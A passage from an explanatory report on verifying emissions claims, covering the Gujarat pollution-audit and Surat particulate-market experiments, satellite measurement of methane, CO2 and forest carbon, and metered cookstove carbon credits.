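Under the last rule, the least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500. The accuracy score averaged the differences across pollutants, so errors in opposite directions cancelled out and auditors lost money mainly for bias. The rate applied to all of an audit firm's work in the scheme, so a firm with 15 plants to audit would lose 262,500 rupees, or about $5,250, if it fell from the top rate to the bottom. A single plant that wanted a false report would have had to offer enough to make up for that risk.

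Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors of these plants did not know that their readings could be checked, and the regulator never saw the results.

### Readings just below the limit

The legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney gas, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported 73% of plants between 113 and 150 milligrams and 7% above the limit. The colleges found 19% of the same plants in that range and 59% above the limit.

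The repeat readings showed no cluster just below the limit. They would have shown one if plants were spending only as much on filters as they needed to comply, or if officials had set the limit at a level that most plants already met. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had. An auditor who has measured nothing doesn't know which plants are clean, and a figure slightly below the limit is unlikely to attract attention.

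The regression results for all eight pollutants imply roughly these shares of readings:

| | Old system: auditors | Old system: repeat readings | New system: auditors | New system: repeat readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |
| Between 75% and 100% of the limit | 37% | 10% | 18% | 9% |

Under the new system, the auditors' exaggeration of compliance fell from 29 percentage points to 5, but some false reporting continued. Auditors reported particulate readings just below the limit at 39% of plants, while the colleges found such readings at only 14%.

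Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year and 15 in the second, so Duflo and colleagues could test whether the new system had simply attracted more honest firms. They found that the same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. The evidence from repeat readings is weaker, because there were fewer of them for these firms and the improvement in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.12). Still, much the same people seem to have reported differently when their incentives changed.

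### The response of the plants

About six months after the last audits, survey teams measured pollution at both groups of plants and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Most of the improvement was in waste water, where pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic pollution in water, that would be a reduction of about 61 milligrams per litre, about twice the legal limit of 30. Air pollution was only 0.05 standard deviations lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

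The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all of the cuts. They probably did so because honest audits put them at much greater risk of punishment, while plants slightly over the limit still had little to fear. According to the regulator's records, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when inspectors found a reading up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when the reading was above ten times the limit.

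Part of the measured difference also comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the overall reduction shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the high readings were genuine because these plants had a history of violations, but the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

### Which parts of the package worked

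The researchers changed the auditors' assignment, the source and size of their fee, and the repeat readings all at once because they had too few plants to test each change separately. The experiment therefore can't show that changing who pays is enough on its own.

The bonus for accuracy started a year later than the other changes, which provides some evidence of its separate effect. The pollution that auditors reported under the new system had been falling during 2009, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. Reports under the old system stayed flat. The bonus probably made auditors more honest, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else that changed at the new year could explain the jump. Tentative evidence suggests that repeat readings also improve accuracy by themselves, because auditors under the old system reported more accurately after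 the colleges had rechecked one of their plants.

The data don't separate the effects of random assignment, the central fund and the higher fee. Duflo and colleagues argue that each would be weak alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even if a fund paid them. An auditor assigned at random for 24,000 rupees couldn't afford the laboratory work. Without repeat readings, an auditor could take a higher fee and keep inventing numbers. In China's carbon market, public hiring alone did not stop people from signing for checks they had not done.

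### The particulate market in Surat

The second experiment replaced occasional samples with continuous monitors in the chimneys. For *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?*, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2025) worked with the same regulator and 318 large plants in and around Surat, mostly textile factories that burned coal or lignite.

All of these plants had to install monitors. *Continuous Emissions Monitoring Systems (CEMS) in India* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2020) reports that the monitors had no effect on emissions in an earlier trial without a market. The regulator could legally penalise a plant only on the basis of samples that staff had taken in person, not on monitor readings.

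The researchers then randomly placed 162 plants in a cap-and-trade market and left 156 under the existing rules. The regulator capped the market plants' combined emissions at 280 tonnes of particulates a month, later lowering this to 170 tonnes. It gave away 80% of the permits and auctioned the rest. Each permit covered one kilogram and cost between 5 and 16 rupees, depending on the week. After each compliance period of about a month, the regulator deducted 200 rupees from a plant's deposit for every kilogram its permits didn't cover.

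The regulator enforced the fines. In the first period, one plant emitted 4,716 kilograms but held permits for only 1,456, so it owed 200 rupees for each of the 3,260 excess kilograms, or 652,000 rupees in total. It had never posted its deposit, and the regulator ordered it to close. The plant paid and reopened two weeks later.

### Calibration and missing readings

Most plants bought the simpler kind of monitor, which gives the mass of particulates per hour. The others bought monitors that measure concentration. In the paper's online appendix, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2024) convert each chimney's raw readings into emissions with

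corrected reading = m × raw reading + c

where m and c come from a calibration test. Suppose the monitor reads 2 and then 4 while samples from the chimney show 3 and 7 kilograms an hour. Then m is 2 and c is −1, so a later raw reading of 3 means 5 kilograms an hour.

The regulator filled gaps in a plant's data with high values when calculating how many permits it owed, and used higher values as the share of missing data grew. The American rules for stack monitors are similar. Market plants therefore reported more of their data than the others, which had nearly caught up by the end, when average reporting exceeded 85%. Monitors elsewhere in India were much less reliable. CEEW, an Indian research organisation, found that average data availability in 2020 ranged from 10% under Assam's pollution board to 67% under Meghalaya's.

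After the Covid lockdown, the rule assigned high emissions to many plants that were still closed, because their monitors were sending no data. This would have left 37 of them short of permits, so the regulator gave them extra. China's default for untested coal had the same weakness.

A penalty value is no use for estimating the market's effect, because it deliberately overstates emissions. Greenstone and colleagues instead tried several neutral ways of filling the gaps. Converted from logarithms to ordinary percentages, their main estimates are:

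| How the researchers filled gaps | Reduction in particulates |
|---|---|
| From the same chimney in the same month, leaving out months without data | 18% |
| Months without data: the same chimney's average over the whole experiment | 25% |
| Months without data: that month's average for the plant's own group | 27% |

The paper rounds the effect to 20–30%. The first estimate needs the fewest assumptions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 29%. The last estimate adds little evidence because it assumes that the difference between the two groups was the same among plants that did not report as among those that did.

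False readings are a more serious worry. Only the market plants had to pay for what their monitors recorded, so only they gained by making a monitor read low. Successful tampering would look like a cut in pollution in the data. The researchers tested how sensitive their results were to missing readings, but this can't rule out false ones. Permit prices make widespread tampering unlikely, though a minority of plants could still have done it. If tampering had been easy and safe, few plants would have needed to buy permits, and the price would have stayed at the official minimum of 5 rupees instead of tripling in some weeks. Unannounced repeat readings, like those in the audit experiment, would be a more direct test.

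### Compliance and cost

Plants in the market held enough permits in 99% of cases, or 97% without the extra permits they received after the lockdown. Before the market, 66% of the same plants had met the limit on concentration. These figures measure different things, since a plant with high emissions can comply with the market by buying permits. But the plants' total emissions also stayed within the cap, except in one period, when they exceeded it by 3%, so the high compliance rate reflected a real limit on emissions.

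The researchers estimate that the market cut the cost of reaching the same level of emissions by 11%. This figure comes from a model, not a direct comparison of what the two groups spent. They used thousands of permit bids to estimate each plant's costs, assuming that a plant's bid reveals what it would cost to cut emissions by one more kilogram.

In one example, two plants each emit 1,090 kilograms a month. Cutting another kilogram would cost the first about 6 rupees and the second about 14. At a permit price of 11.25 rupees, the first plant cuts its emissions to 366 kilograms and sells permits, while the second buys them and emits 1,814. Together they still emit 2,180 kilograms, but both save money. To estimate costs without trading, the researchers assumed that emissions would be spread across the market plants as they were across the plants outside the market.

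The 11% figure excludes the cost of the monitors, about $5,000 per plant a year. If the market expanded to all of Surat's plants and cut emissions by 30%, Greenstone and colleagues calculate that the average plant would spend $648 less a year on controlling pollution, which would cover only a small part of the cost of its monitor. The case for the market therefore depends on health, because the benefits of such a cut, including longer lives, would be at least 25 times the costs.

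### From particulates to carbon

Carbon should be easier to verify than particulates in one respect. The Maharashtra Pollution Control Board's *Continuous emissions monitoring and pilot Emissions Trading Scheme (ETS) for particulate matter* (2013) points out that CO2 emissions can be calculated from the fuel. A second team could therefore check them without relying on the monitor. Particulate emissions can't be calculated reliably this way because they depend on how well the fuel burns and whether the filters are running.

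The Gujarat package would help with only some of the problems in carbon credits. The colleges could check a reading by sampling the same pipe ten days later, but nobody can check a baseline that way. An honest auditor with a fixed fee would still approve any inflated baseline that the rules allow. A second team would also have to draw its own sample of homes. Otherwise, it might revisit only those where project staff had already repaired the stoves, as C-Quest's staff allegedly did.

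The results also depended on the regulator. In the year before the audit experiment, Gujarat's board had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten, so owners had reason to fear an honest report. A carbon registry can refuse to issue credits, but it earns more when it issues them, so it is a poor choice to run the fund that pays the verifiers. A team of economists was also closely involved in both experiments, and each covered only about two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the repeat readings might eventually collude with the auditors.

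### Adoption and objections

Gujarat expanded the market in September 2022 to include the plants that had stayed outside it, and a second particulate market opened in Ahmedabad a year later. Neighbouring Maharashtra is developing a market for sulphur dioxide. An expert quoted in *India pioneers emissions market for particulate matter* thinks it may take years for such markets to make an appreciable difference in India.

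In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no market in which anyone other than the audited party hired the auditor. India's government has since adopted part of their idea in its Environment Audit Rules, which Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* dates to 29 August 2025. The rules create a profession of registered auditors and, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*, provide for assigning them at random. The preamble mentions carbon trading as one area that better audits could support.

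The rules leave the fees and the method of random assignment, among other matters, to later guidelines, according to *Corporate Affairs Bulletin*. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that the auditors can be hired by state regulators and by companies that want to check their own compliance. If a company can also choose its auditor, the old conflict of interest returns.

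Carbon markets have tried only parts of the Gujarat reforms, such as verifiers hired by the government in China, a belated rule on changing site inspectors in Germany, and forest-mapping contractors hired by Verra. For most credits, the developer still chooses and pays the verifier.

One objection to going further is cost. In Gujarat, the fixed fee was 21,000 rupees ($420) higher than the usual price of an audit. The researchers put the total cost of the reform, including the plants' spending on pollution equipment, at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, but they call these figures tentative. Carbon projects are more expensive to visit than these plants. If a repeat check costs $20,000 and a registry checks one project in five, the average cost is $4,000 per project. For a stove project with 28,500 credits, that is 14 cents a credit, or about 2% of the average price of $6.10.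 For a project with only 1,000 credits, it is $4 a credit, so small projects would need a lower charge.

Random assignment also requires enough qualified firms. A specialist in refrigerant plants may know little about forests, and if only two firms can audit a type of project, choosing between them at random doesn't give either much independence from the developers. Where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year.

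Liability is harder to settle. A developer who chose a careless verifier bears some responsibility for the result. If a registry had assigned that verifier and later cancelled the credits, the developer and the buyers could reasonably blame the registry. Contracts would have to specify who replaces the credits, and a registry that might have to pay for them would have a stronger reason to check its verifiers' work.

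## What satellites can and cannot check

Satellites supply some measurements that neither verifiers nor developers can alter, which a registry could use if it doubts its verifiers. In earlier cases, satellite data were used to date the gas tanks in Xinjiang, measure clearing in tropical forests and question sulphur readings from Chinese smokestacks. Methane leaks, CO2 from power stations and carbon in trees each pose a different problem, so how far a satellite can check a tonne depends on what is being measured.

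### Measuring a methane leak

Methane absorbs sunlight at certain infrared wavelengths. Sunlight passes down through the air, reflects off the ground and travels back up to the satellite, where a spectrometer measures how much light arrives at each wavelength. If ordinary air lets through 80% of the light at one of the wavelengths methane absorbs, but only 76% gets through above a leaking well, the air above the well contains ln 0.76 / ln 0.80 = 1.23 times the usual amount of methane, because the light that gets through falls exponentially as methane increases. Dark ground also dims the light, but it dims neighbouring wavelengths too, so analysts compare many wavelengths to tell the two apart. Adding up the excess methane in every pixel gives the mass of the plume.

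Most analysts then calculate the leak rate like this:

Q = U × M / L

The well's leak rate is UM/L, where U is the wind speed, M the mass of methane in the plume and L the plume's length. If the wind blows at 3 metres per second and the plume is 1,000 metres long, gas takes about 333 seconds to travel its length, so the plume contains the methane leaked in that time. If it holds 500 kg, the well is leaking 1.5 kg a second, or 5.4 tonnes an hour.

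A 30% error in the wind speed U produces a 30% error in the leak rate Q, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3.8 to 7.0 tonnes an hour even if the spectrometer is perfect. The satellite doesn't measure the wind, so analysts usually take it from a weather model, and many then convert it to an "effective" speed for the plume. One common formula multiplies the wind speed at a height of 10 metres by 0.34 and adds 0.44, so a wind of about 7.5 metres per second becomes an effective speed of 3. Because the 0.44 is constant, a 30% error in that 10-metre wind changes the calculated leak rate by about 26%.

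### A year of blind tests

Researchers from Stanford and the University of Michigan tested these methods throughout 2025. They released metered amounts of methane at a site in Arizona as satellites passed overhead, and on about a third of occasions released nothing. Their equipment could release up to about 1,250 kg an hour. Fifteen teams of analysts took part, and those that submitted results did so before learning the true rates. The supplement to *Unlocking credible space-based methane sensing through a year-long single-blind test* gives the results for each team, including these:

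| Satellite | Analysts | Time between visits | Releases detected | False alarms when nothing was released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GHGSat (16 satellites) | GHGSat | 1–2 days | 47 of 51 | 1 of 9 |
| Tanager-1 | Carbon Mapper | About a week | 31 of 31 | 0 of 5 |
| EnMAP | UN methane observatory | 4 days at best | 29 of 36 | 0 of 4 |
| Sentinel-2 | UN methane observatory | Every few days | 1 of 63 | 0 of 59 |
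| Sentinel-2 | Orbio Earth | Every few days | 38 of 50 | 23 of 42 |

GHGSat and Tanager-1 were built to find methane. They photograph small areas chosen in advance, about 12 km across for GHGSat. Sentinel-2 is a general-purpose European satellite that scans a strip 290 km wide and routinely covers the world's land, but it records the relevant part of the spectrum in only two broad bands. It can normally detect only leaks of more than a tonne an hour, so most of the test releases were too small for it to detect.

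The last two rows therefore mostly reflect how analysts handle images that are nearly too faint to use. The UN team reported almost no plumes, but every plume it reported was real. Orbio Earth found three-quarters of the releases but also reported a plume in more than half of the images where there was none. The UN team's caution makes sense for a programme that sends alerts to governments, since a few false alerts would give operators a reason to ignore the rest.

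AI tools don't remove the trade-off between missed plumes and false alarms. Teams that relied on AI reported plumes in 19% of the blank scenes, compared with 4% for the others. The difference came from Sentinel-2 and the similar Landsat satellites, and was not significant for the more capable instruments. *Global monitoring of methane point sources using deep learning* (2026) describes a model that found five of seven test releases in images from EMIT, a NASA instrument on the International Space Station. A sixth release was visible in the model's methane map but fell below the threshold for reporting a plume. A lower threshold would have caught it but risked more false alarms.

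Estimating the size of a leak is harder than finding it. When the true rate rose by 100 kg an hour, Carbon Mapper's estimates rose by an average of 94 kg (95% confidence interval 65 to 124) and GHGSat's by 83 kg (66 to 100). For the eight teams that analysed EnMAP images, the average increase ranged from 39 to 95 kg. For a release of 800 kg an hour, the lines fitted to their results give about 1,100 kg for the French company Kayrros and 570 kg for Nanjing University. Both used images from the same satellite, so much of the disagreement must come from how they processed the images, outlined the plume and chose the wind speed. The winds that teams used agreed only weakly to moderately with those measured at the site.

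Conditions were also favourable in these tests, because the analysts knew where to look and the ground was bright and uniform. Under good conditions, Tanager-1 should be able to detect leaks of about 64 to 126 kg an hour. But in the oil fields of the Permian Basin, the number of plumes it detects falls off below 200 to 400 kg an hour, even though smaller leaks should be more common. Even in Arizona, clouds spoiled 42 of GHGSat's 107 test occasions.

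### From one plume to a year of emissions

An image of a plume shows the leak rate over a few minutes, but a carbon market needs a total for the year. If the leak of 5.4 tonnes an hour never stops, it releases 47,300 tonnes of methane a year, or about 1.3 million tonnes of CO2e if each tonne of methane counts as 28 tonnes of CO2e. If the plume came from a worker venting a pipe for six hours, the total is only 32 tonnes of methane, or about 900 tonnes of CO2e, and the image would look the same. Frequent visits can narrow this range, but even daily images taken around the same daytime hour would miss a plant that vents gas only at night.

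Satellites that detect single plumes also miss the many leaks too small to form a visible one. The Environmental Defense Fund's satellite MethaneSAT, launched in March 2024, was designed to measure total methane emissions from a whole oil and gas region, including small leaks. It stopped responding on 20 June 2025, and nearly 400 attempts to reach it failed. Pictures showed the spacecraft intact but pointing the wrong way. Investigators narrowed the failure to the flight computer or the power system but never found the cause.

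MethaneSAT collected data over regions that produce half of the world's onshore oil and gas. It found 50% more methane than two widely used inventories, which rely mainly on emission factors and engineering estimates. Where gas made up at least a fifth of the energy produced, measured emissions were three times the inventory figure, but where oil dominated they were 30% below it. Adding 50% to every inventory figure would therefore make the estimates for oil regions less accurate. For example, if an inventory gives 100 tonnes for a region where the satellite measured 70, the adjusted figure would be 150, more than twice the measurement.

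In eight American oil and gas basins, low-producing areas accounted for less than 7% of production but 40% of the emissions from the parts used only for production. A regulator who looked only for the largest plumes would miss much of what these areas emit.

The blind test can't confirm these results. The researchers in Arizona released methane for MethaneSAT 12 times before the satellite failed, but the MethaneSAT team submitted no estimates, and the researchers say the reasons were not made clear to them. The fund also campaigns for stricter methane rules, though that doesn't explain why it would publish figures for oil regions that are lower than the inventories.

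### What happens after an alert

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) uses its Methane Alert and Response System to tell governments and companies about large methane plumes that satellites have detected. UN News' *Most major methane leak alerts ignored despite climate threat* (2025) put the share of alerts that led to action at around 12%, and UNEP (2026) put the response rate at 13% in June. An alert counts as answered once someone has investigated it and sent information back, even if nothing has been repaired. UNEP wants countries to reach a response rate of 80% by 2030, and only ten had reached it.

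Countries respond to satellite methane alerts at very different rates. Baker (2026) reports in *UN satellite programme curbs more than 40 methane ‘super-emitters’ since 2023* that the United States received alerts about 350 sources in 2025, more than any other country, and responded to 2% of them. Turkmenistan responded to 21%, and Argentina, Mexico and Brazil responded to all of theirs. Technical capacity to investigate leaks clearly doesn't explain the difference between the United States and Mexico.

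By November 2026 UNEP had confirmed that operators had dealt with 46 major sources in 13 countries, according to Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026). One repair, in Algeria, ended a decades-long leak. But the system had notified operators of more than 1,500 oil and gas sources by the spring, so the confirmed successes are around 3% of the total.

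*Three years of UNEP's Methane Alert and Response System* (Irakulis-Loitxate, Demeter and colleagues, 2026), written by people who run the system, reports that most of the plumes explained to them came from short events that the operator was permitted to carry out, including planned work and emergency releases. An alert can arrive up to 15 days after the satellite image, by which time such an event is over. The explanations cover only about 170 sources and come from governments and companies, which have an interest in their being believed. Operators with a neglected leak may also be less likely to respond.

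Alerts would have more effect if the law required operators to respond. In the United States, the EPA's Super Emitter Program lets approved outside groups report large leaks, which operators then have to investigate. In October 2026 the agency said it would propose abolishing the programme, according to Spark Climate Solutions' *Methane Action Needs Coordination Now More Than Ever*.

Until the European Union's methane rules for fossil fuel imports apply, a satellite may reveal a leak at a foreign gas field without the European buyer having to do anything about it. Importers of oil, gas and coal were due to show from January 2027 that their suppliers monitor, report and verify methane to a standard equivalent to the EU's. The Brussels Times' *EU delays methane rules for fossil fuel imports, citing energy-market pressures* (2026) reports that negotiators moved the date to January 2029. They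 also postponed the reporting of methane per unit of energy, for importers and EU producers alike, from August 2028 to August 2030. Importers had warned that they might not find enough compliant fuel while conflict in the Middle East was straining supplies. The European Parliament approved the deal on 26 November by 341 votes to 224, but it still needed formal endorsement, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back 2-year delay of methane monitoring for EU's energy importers* (2026).

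### CO2 from a power station

The coal unit in the smokestack example emits 470 tonnes of CO2 an hour, 87 times the mass of methane from the leak, but its plume is harder to measure because the air already contains so much CO2. Above each square metre of ground there are about 11 grams of methane and 6,700 grams of CO2. If both plumes are 200 metres wide and the wind is 3 metres per second, the leak adds 2.5 grams of methane per square metre, an increase of 23%, while the coal unit adds 218 grams of CO2, an increase of 3%.

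The contrast shrinks further in a coarse image. Across a pixel 2 km wide, the power station's CO2 raises the total by 0.3%, or about 1.4 parts per million. Plants and soils also take up and release CO2, and a distant city can shift the background by a similar amount. Tanager-1 has much smaller pixels and should detect CO2 sources as small as roughly 10 to 19 tonnes an hour under good conditions. That is about 150 times its detection limit for methane, but low enough to find any large coal plant.

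A regulator already knows where a plant is, but wants to know whether the plant's CO2 monitor reads 5% low. Satellite estimates of CO2 emissions depend on wind data, as methane estimates do. If a single estimate has a random error of 20%, an analyst would need to average 64 clear passes to reduce the error to 2.5%, small enough to make a 5% discrepancy stand out. The analyst would also have to compare each pass with the monitor's reading for the same hour, since the plant's output changes. If the weather model always understates the wind at that site, averaging more passes will not remove the resulting error.

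Europe's Copernicus CO2 Monitoring mission (CO2M) should increase the number of passes. It will have three satellites, each scanning a strip about 250 km wide in 2 km pixels. They are designed for a precision of about 0.7 parts per million, so the example plume's signal would be twice the noise. To locate the plume, the satellites will also measure nitrogen dioxide, which comes from the same chimneys and has a very low natural background. This works less well at plants that remove most of their nitrogen oxides. The European Space Agency plans the first launch for 2027 at the earliest.

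Climate TRACE, a coalition of non-profit groups, companies and universities co-founded by Al Gore, publishes CO2 figures for individual power plants worldwide. It estimates these figures rather than measuring the CO2. For some plants, a machine-learning model estimates how hard the plant is running from satellite images of water vapour rising from cooling towers and chimneys. The model was trained on plants whose hourly output is public. Climate TRACE then multiplies the estimated output by an emission factor. For plants without a usable vapour plume, it uses the plant's capacity and typical operating rates instead.

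Kevin Gurney and colleagues compared these figures with American plant data in a 2024 article in *Environmental Research Letters*. They objected that the image-based method covered only a small minority of plants and that estimates for individual plants among the rest could be far off. Such errors are expected when estimates rely on typical rates. If coal plants in a region run for an average of 5,000 hours a year and the example unit runs for 7,000, its estimate will be 29% too low. These errors largely cancel out in a national total, so the figures are more useful for estimating the total of a country that publishes nothing than for checking one plant's report.

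Climate TRACE could not have exposed the forged coal tests in China even with a perfect estimate of output, because it has to assume a value for the carbon in the coal. Measuring CO2 directly would avoid that assumption, but the measurement would have to detect a small difference, since the false test in the earlier example lowered reported emissions by only about 5%.

### Seeing a forest and weighing it

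Satellites are much better at detecting forest clearing than at measuring how much carbon the forest held. Clearing a hectare changes its colour and texture, and Landsat has photographed the world's forests for decades. A clear-cut in dense rainforest is easy to detect, but the detection errors discussed earlier are serious in dry woodland, and loggers who take only a few trees may leave the canopy looking intact.

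Satellites can only estimate the weight of trees indirectly. Lasers measure the height of the canopy, and radar measures how strongly the vegetation reflects radio waves. Researchers then relate those signals to field plots, where surveyors have measured the trunks with a tape. The surveyors estimate the trees' weight from these measurements, using equations based on the relatively few trees that have been cut down and weighed. Any error in the equations carries over into maps made from the satellite data.

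Compared with field plots, satellite biomass maps tend to overestimate biomass in sparse forest and underestimate it in dense forest. This is partly because the radar signal saturates. Short radar waves bounce off leaves and small branches near the top, so once the canopy closes, a heavier forest returns almost the same signal as a lighter one.

Two radar satellites launched in 2025 use longer wavelengths. The European Space Agency's Biomass, launched in April, carries the first radar in space with a wavelength of about 70 cm, which passes through leaves and reflects mainly from trunks and large branches. NISAR, a joint American and Indian satellite launched in July, uses wavelengths of about 24 and 9 cm. Both had returned their first images by the end of September 2025. NISAR covers nearly all land twice every 12 days, through cloud and at night, so it is well suited to spotting new clearings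 in the wet tropics. Its designers expect useful biomass estimates only in forests with up to about 100 tonnes per hectare. Many rainforests hold several times that, and the Biomass satellite is meant to measure those forests. However, it can't operate over North America or Europe because its signal would interfere with military tracking radars, so it won't help to check California's credits.

The target for the Biomass satellite is an error of about 20% in each four-hectare square, or 60 tonnes per hectare for a forest with 300 tonnes of CO2 per hectare. Clearing the square removes nearly all 300 tonnes, which is much larger than the error. If the forest is growing by 6 tonnes per hectare a year, it takes ten years of growth to equal the error of one map. Comparing two maps with independent errors raises the uncertainty to 85 tonnes per hectare, or 14 years of growth. Radar maps are therefore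 a poor way to check a few years of regrowth on a single plot.

Averaging over a whole project nearly eliminates the random part of the error. A project of 10,000 hectares contains 2,500 such squares, so an independent error of 20% in each square falls to 0.4% for the project. An error that all the squares share, for example from a wrong equation for the local tree species, doesn't shrink. Its effect depends on the crediting formula. A tropical project's credits are roughly the hectares saved times the carbon per hectare, so a map that reads 10% too high yields 10% too many credits. In the Californian example, credits depend on how far the forest's carbon exceeds the regional average of 90 tonnes an acre. If the map showed 132 tonnes for the ordinary wet forest instead of 120, the difference would rise from 30 tonnes to 42, and the project would receive 40% too many credits. If the regional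 average came from the same map and was also 10% too high, the difference would be 33 tonnes and the excess only 10%.

The Biomass satellite will need time before it can show change. It spends about the first year and a half making a three-dimensional map of the world's forests, and only then begins repeating its global biomass maps. For a project that started in 2015, a 2026 map can show how much carbon is there now, but the starting amount has to come from old surveys or less suitable satellites.

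### No image of the world without the project

More accurate instruments would reduce measurement errors, but none can observe what would have happened without carbon credits. If a landfill owner installs pipes to collect methane and starts selling credits, a satellite can confirm that the methane plume has disappeared, but not whether the owner would have installed the pipes anyway.

Satellites can instead help researchers find places for comparison, as they did for the forest studies. A researcher can look for landfills that had similar plumes but sold no credits, and count how many stopped leaking over the same years. The result is still an estimate, but a developer can't change the images it relies on. Those images already exist for both groups, including from years before anybody had a reason to influence the comparison.

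## Digital reporting: meters, signed data and blockchains

An electricity meter inside a stove can record how much a family cooks on it, which satellites can't measure. Digital MRV starts with such meters and uses sensors and software to do work that people used to do by hand. In a fully digital stove project, the meter replaces household interviews, a SIM card uploads readings that staff would otherwise copy into spreadsheets, a program does the calculation instead of a consultant, and a public ledger supplements the registry's database.

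### From a kilowatt-hour to a credit

In March 2026 the registry Gold Standard announced its first fully digital stove credits, for a project in Bangladesh run by the electric stove company ATEC. According to Gold Standard (2026), a SIM card in each stove sends data on the stove's electricity use to the verifier, Earthood, through a public ledger called Hedera. Earthood audits the readings and the software, and Gold Standard gives the final approval. The first batch was small, at 1,667 tonnes.

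The calculation follows Gold Standard's *Methodology for Metered & Measured Energy Cooking Devices* (2022). For a family that used to cook on wood and now has an ordinary electric stove, its equations reduce to

useful heat = electricity used × efficiency of the electric stove

baseline emissions = useful heat ÷ efficiency of the old fire × emission factor of wood

credits = (baseline emissions − electricity used × emission factor of the grid) × 0.95

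The 0.95 is a flat deduction for leakage. Suppose the family uses 2 kilowatt-hours a day, or 730 a year, on a stove that is 85% efficient. That puts 2.23 gigajoules of heat into the food. An open fire with the method's default efficiency of 10% would need 22.3 gigajoules of wood, about 1.4 tonnes. If 30% of the wood is non-renewable, burning it emits 962 kg of CO2e. Generating the electricity emits 438 kg on a grid that releases 0.6 kg per kilowatt-hour. After the leakage deduction, the family's stove earns about half a credit a year.

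Only the 730 kilowatt-hours came from the meter. The table shows what 1,000 such stoves would earn with different assumptions about the old fire and the wood:

| Efficiency of the old fire | 30% of wood non-renewable | 90% of wood non-renewable |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 498 credits | 1,924 credits |
| 20% | 41 credits | 754 credits |

The meter readings are the same in all four cases, but the highest result is about 47 times the lowest. A developer can't choose freely among the rows, because the 10% default applies to open fires and the most basic stoves, and the 20% default to other traditional wood stoves. A survey or published research has to establish which of these the families used before, so a project with perfect meters may still depend on what people told an interviewer. The method also fixes the baseline emission factor for the whole crediting period, even if some families would have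 bought a gas stove in the meantime.

Errors in the meter do less damage. Because the method calculates both the baseline and the project's emissions from the same reading, a meter that reads 5% high produces 5% too many credits. An error in a separately surveyed baseline causes a proportionally larger error in the credits, as in the earlier stove example.

Running stoves just to inflate the readings would usually lose money, because under the assumptions behind the 498 credits, a kilowatt-hour earns about 0.4 US cents at the average credit price of $6.10, far less than electricity usually costs. Inventing readings costs nothing, so the data need more protection than the stove. The method also caps creditable use at 1 kilowatt-hour per person a day unless independent studies support a higher figure.

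### Offline stoves and extra cooking

When a stove loses its network connection, the 2022 method lets the developer assume that it used as much electricity that day as the average connected stove, provided enough stoves are still online to make a valid sample. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 stoves are online and use 2 kilowatt-hours each, while the other 300 are unplugged. The developer can claim 2,000 kilowatt-hours when the true figure is 1,400, an excess of 43%. A missing reading can therefore earn the developer more than an actual one, whereas the American rules for smokestack monitors make long gaps in the data expensive.

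Gold Standard's *Metered & Measured Energy Cooking Devices* (2026), the new version of the method, requires developers to fill data gaps more cautiously and to have meters or complete fuel sales records for every stove. Until the end of 2030, developers may still meter only a sample in the least developed countries, or where they can prove that full coverage isn't practical.

The new version makes no separate deduction for stacking or rebound, on the grounds that the metered data already reflect both. This is right for stacking, because a family that still cooks on its old fire uses less electricity and earns fewer credits. But rebound leads to excess credits. If a family starts heating bathwater because the new stove makes it easy, the meter records more electricity, and the formula awards credits as if the family would otherwise have burned wood to heat the same water. Rebound was one of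 the remaining errors behind the estimate that metered pellet stoves receive 1.5 times too many credits.

For sub-Saharan Africa and the least developed countries, the new version lets developers assume that making one kilogram of charcoal takes six kilograms of wood, because traditional earth kilns are common there. The CDM's panel had cut its default from six kilograms to four in 2022. The higher figure implies 50% more wood for the same amount of charcoal.

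Electric pressure cookers need a different calculation because a standard efficiency test doesn't capture the energy that pressure saves. The 2022 method instead compares the energy used in cooking trials. Its defaults for small African projects are 3.92 megajoules per person for a meal cooked on charcoal and 0.26 for one cooked in an electric pressure cooker. Each metered kilowatt-hour therefore counts as replacing 15 times as much charcoal energy, or about 1.9 kg of charcoal.

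Jena, Vernekar and colleagues (2024) examined how this works with field data from Ghana. Households had recorded their meals for two weeks, and testers then cooked 13 of the most common dishes on induction stoves and four in pressure cookers. Jena and colleagues concluded that the method was robust and conservative, but that projects could interpret it differently. They did the review for Modern Energy Cooking Services (MECS), a UK-funded research programme that had helped develop the method, and a MECS professor was on the team.

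The review compared crediting methods and did not test the accuracy of stove meters in people's homes. Nobody seems to have published an independent test. The 2022 method makes the manufacturer responsible for calibrating the meters and supplying the evidence, and a manufacturer like ATEC also earns money from the credits. Connecting reference meters to a random sample of stoves would be a fairly cheap way to check their accuracy.

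Measurement can also correct an assumption that is too high. Gold Standard's rules for biogas assume that 10% of the gas leaks. According to Gold Standard's mid-year *Decision Summary* (2025), the developer Sistema.bio metered leakage and deliberate venting at 1 to 3%. Gold Standard let the company use measured values as long as it counts both leakage and venting. A gas meter doesn't detect whether the gas passing through it burns, so Sistema.bio adds temperature sensors as a second check. Staff still have to download the temperature readings by cable.

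### Faster credits

Developers have sometimes waited up to two years for a traditional review. Under Gold Standard's new rules, they can request credits every 90 days. The registry issues 75% of the approved amount at first and the rest after a full-year verification, so ATEC's 1,667 tonnes initially produced about 1,250 credits.

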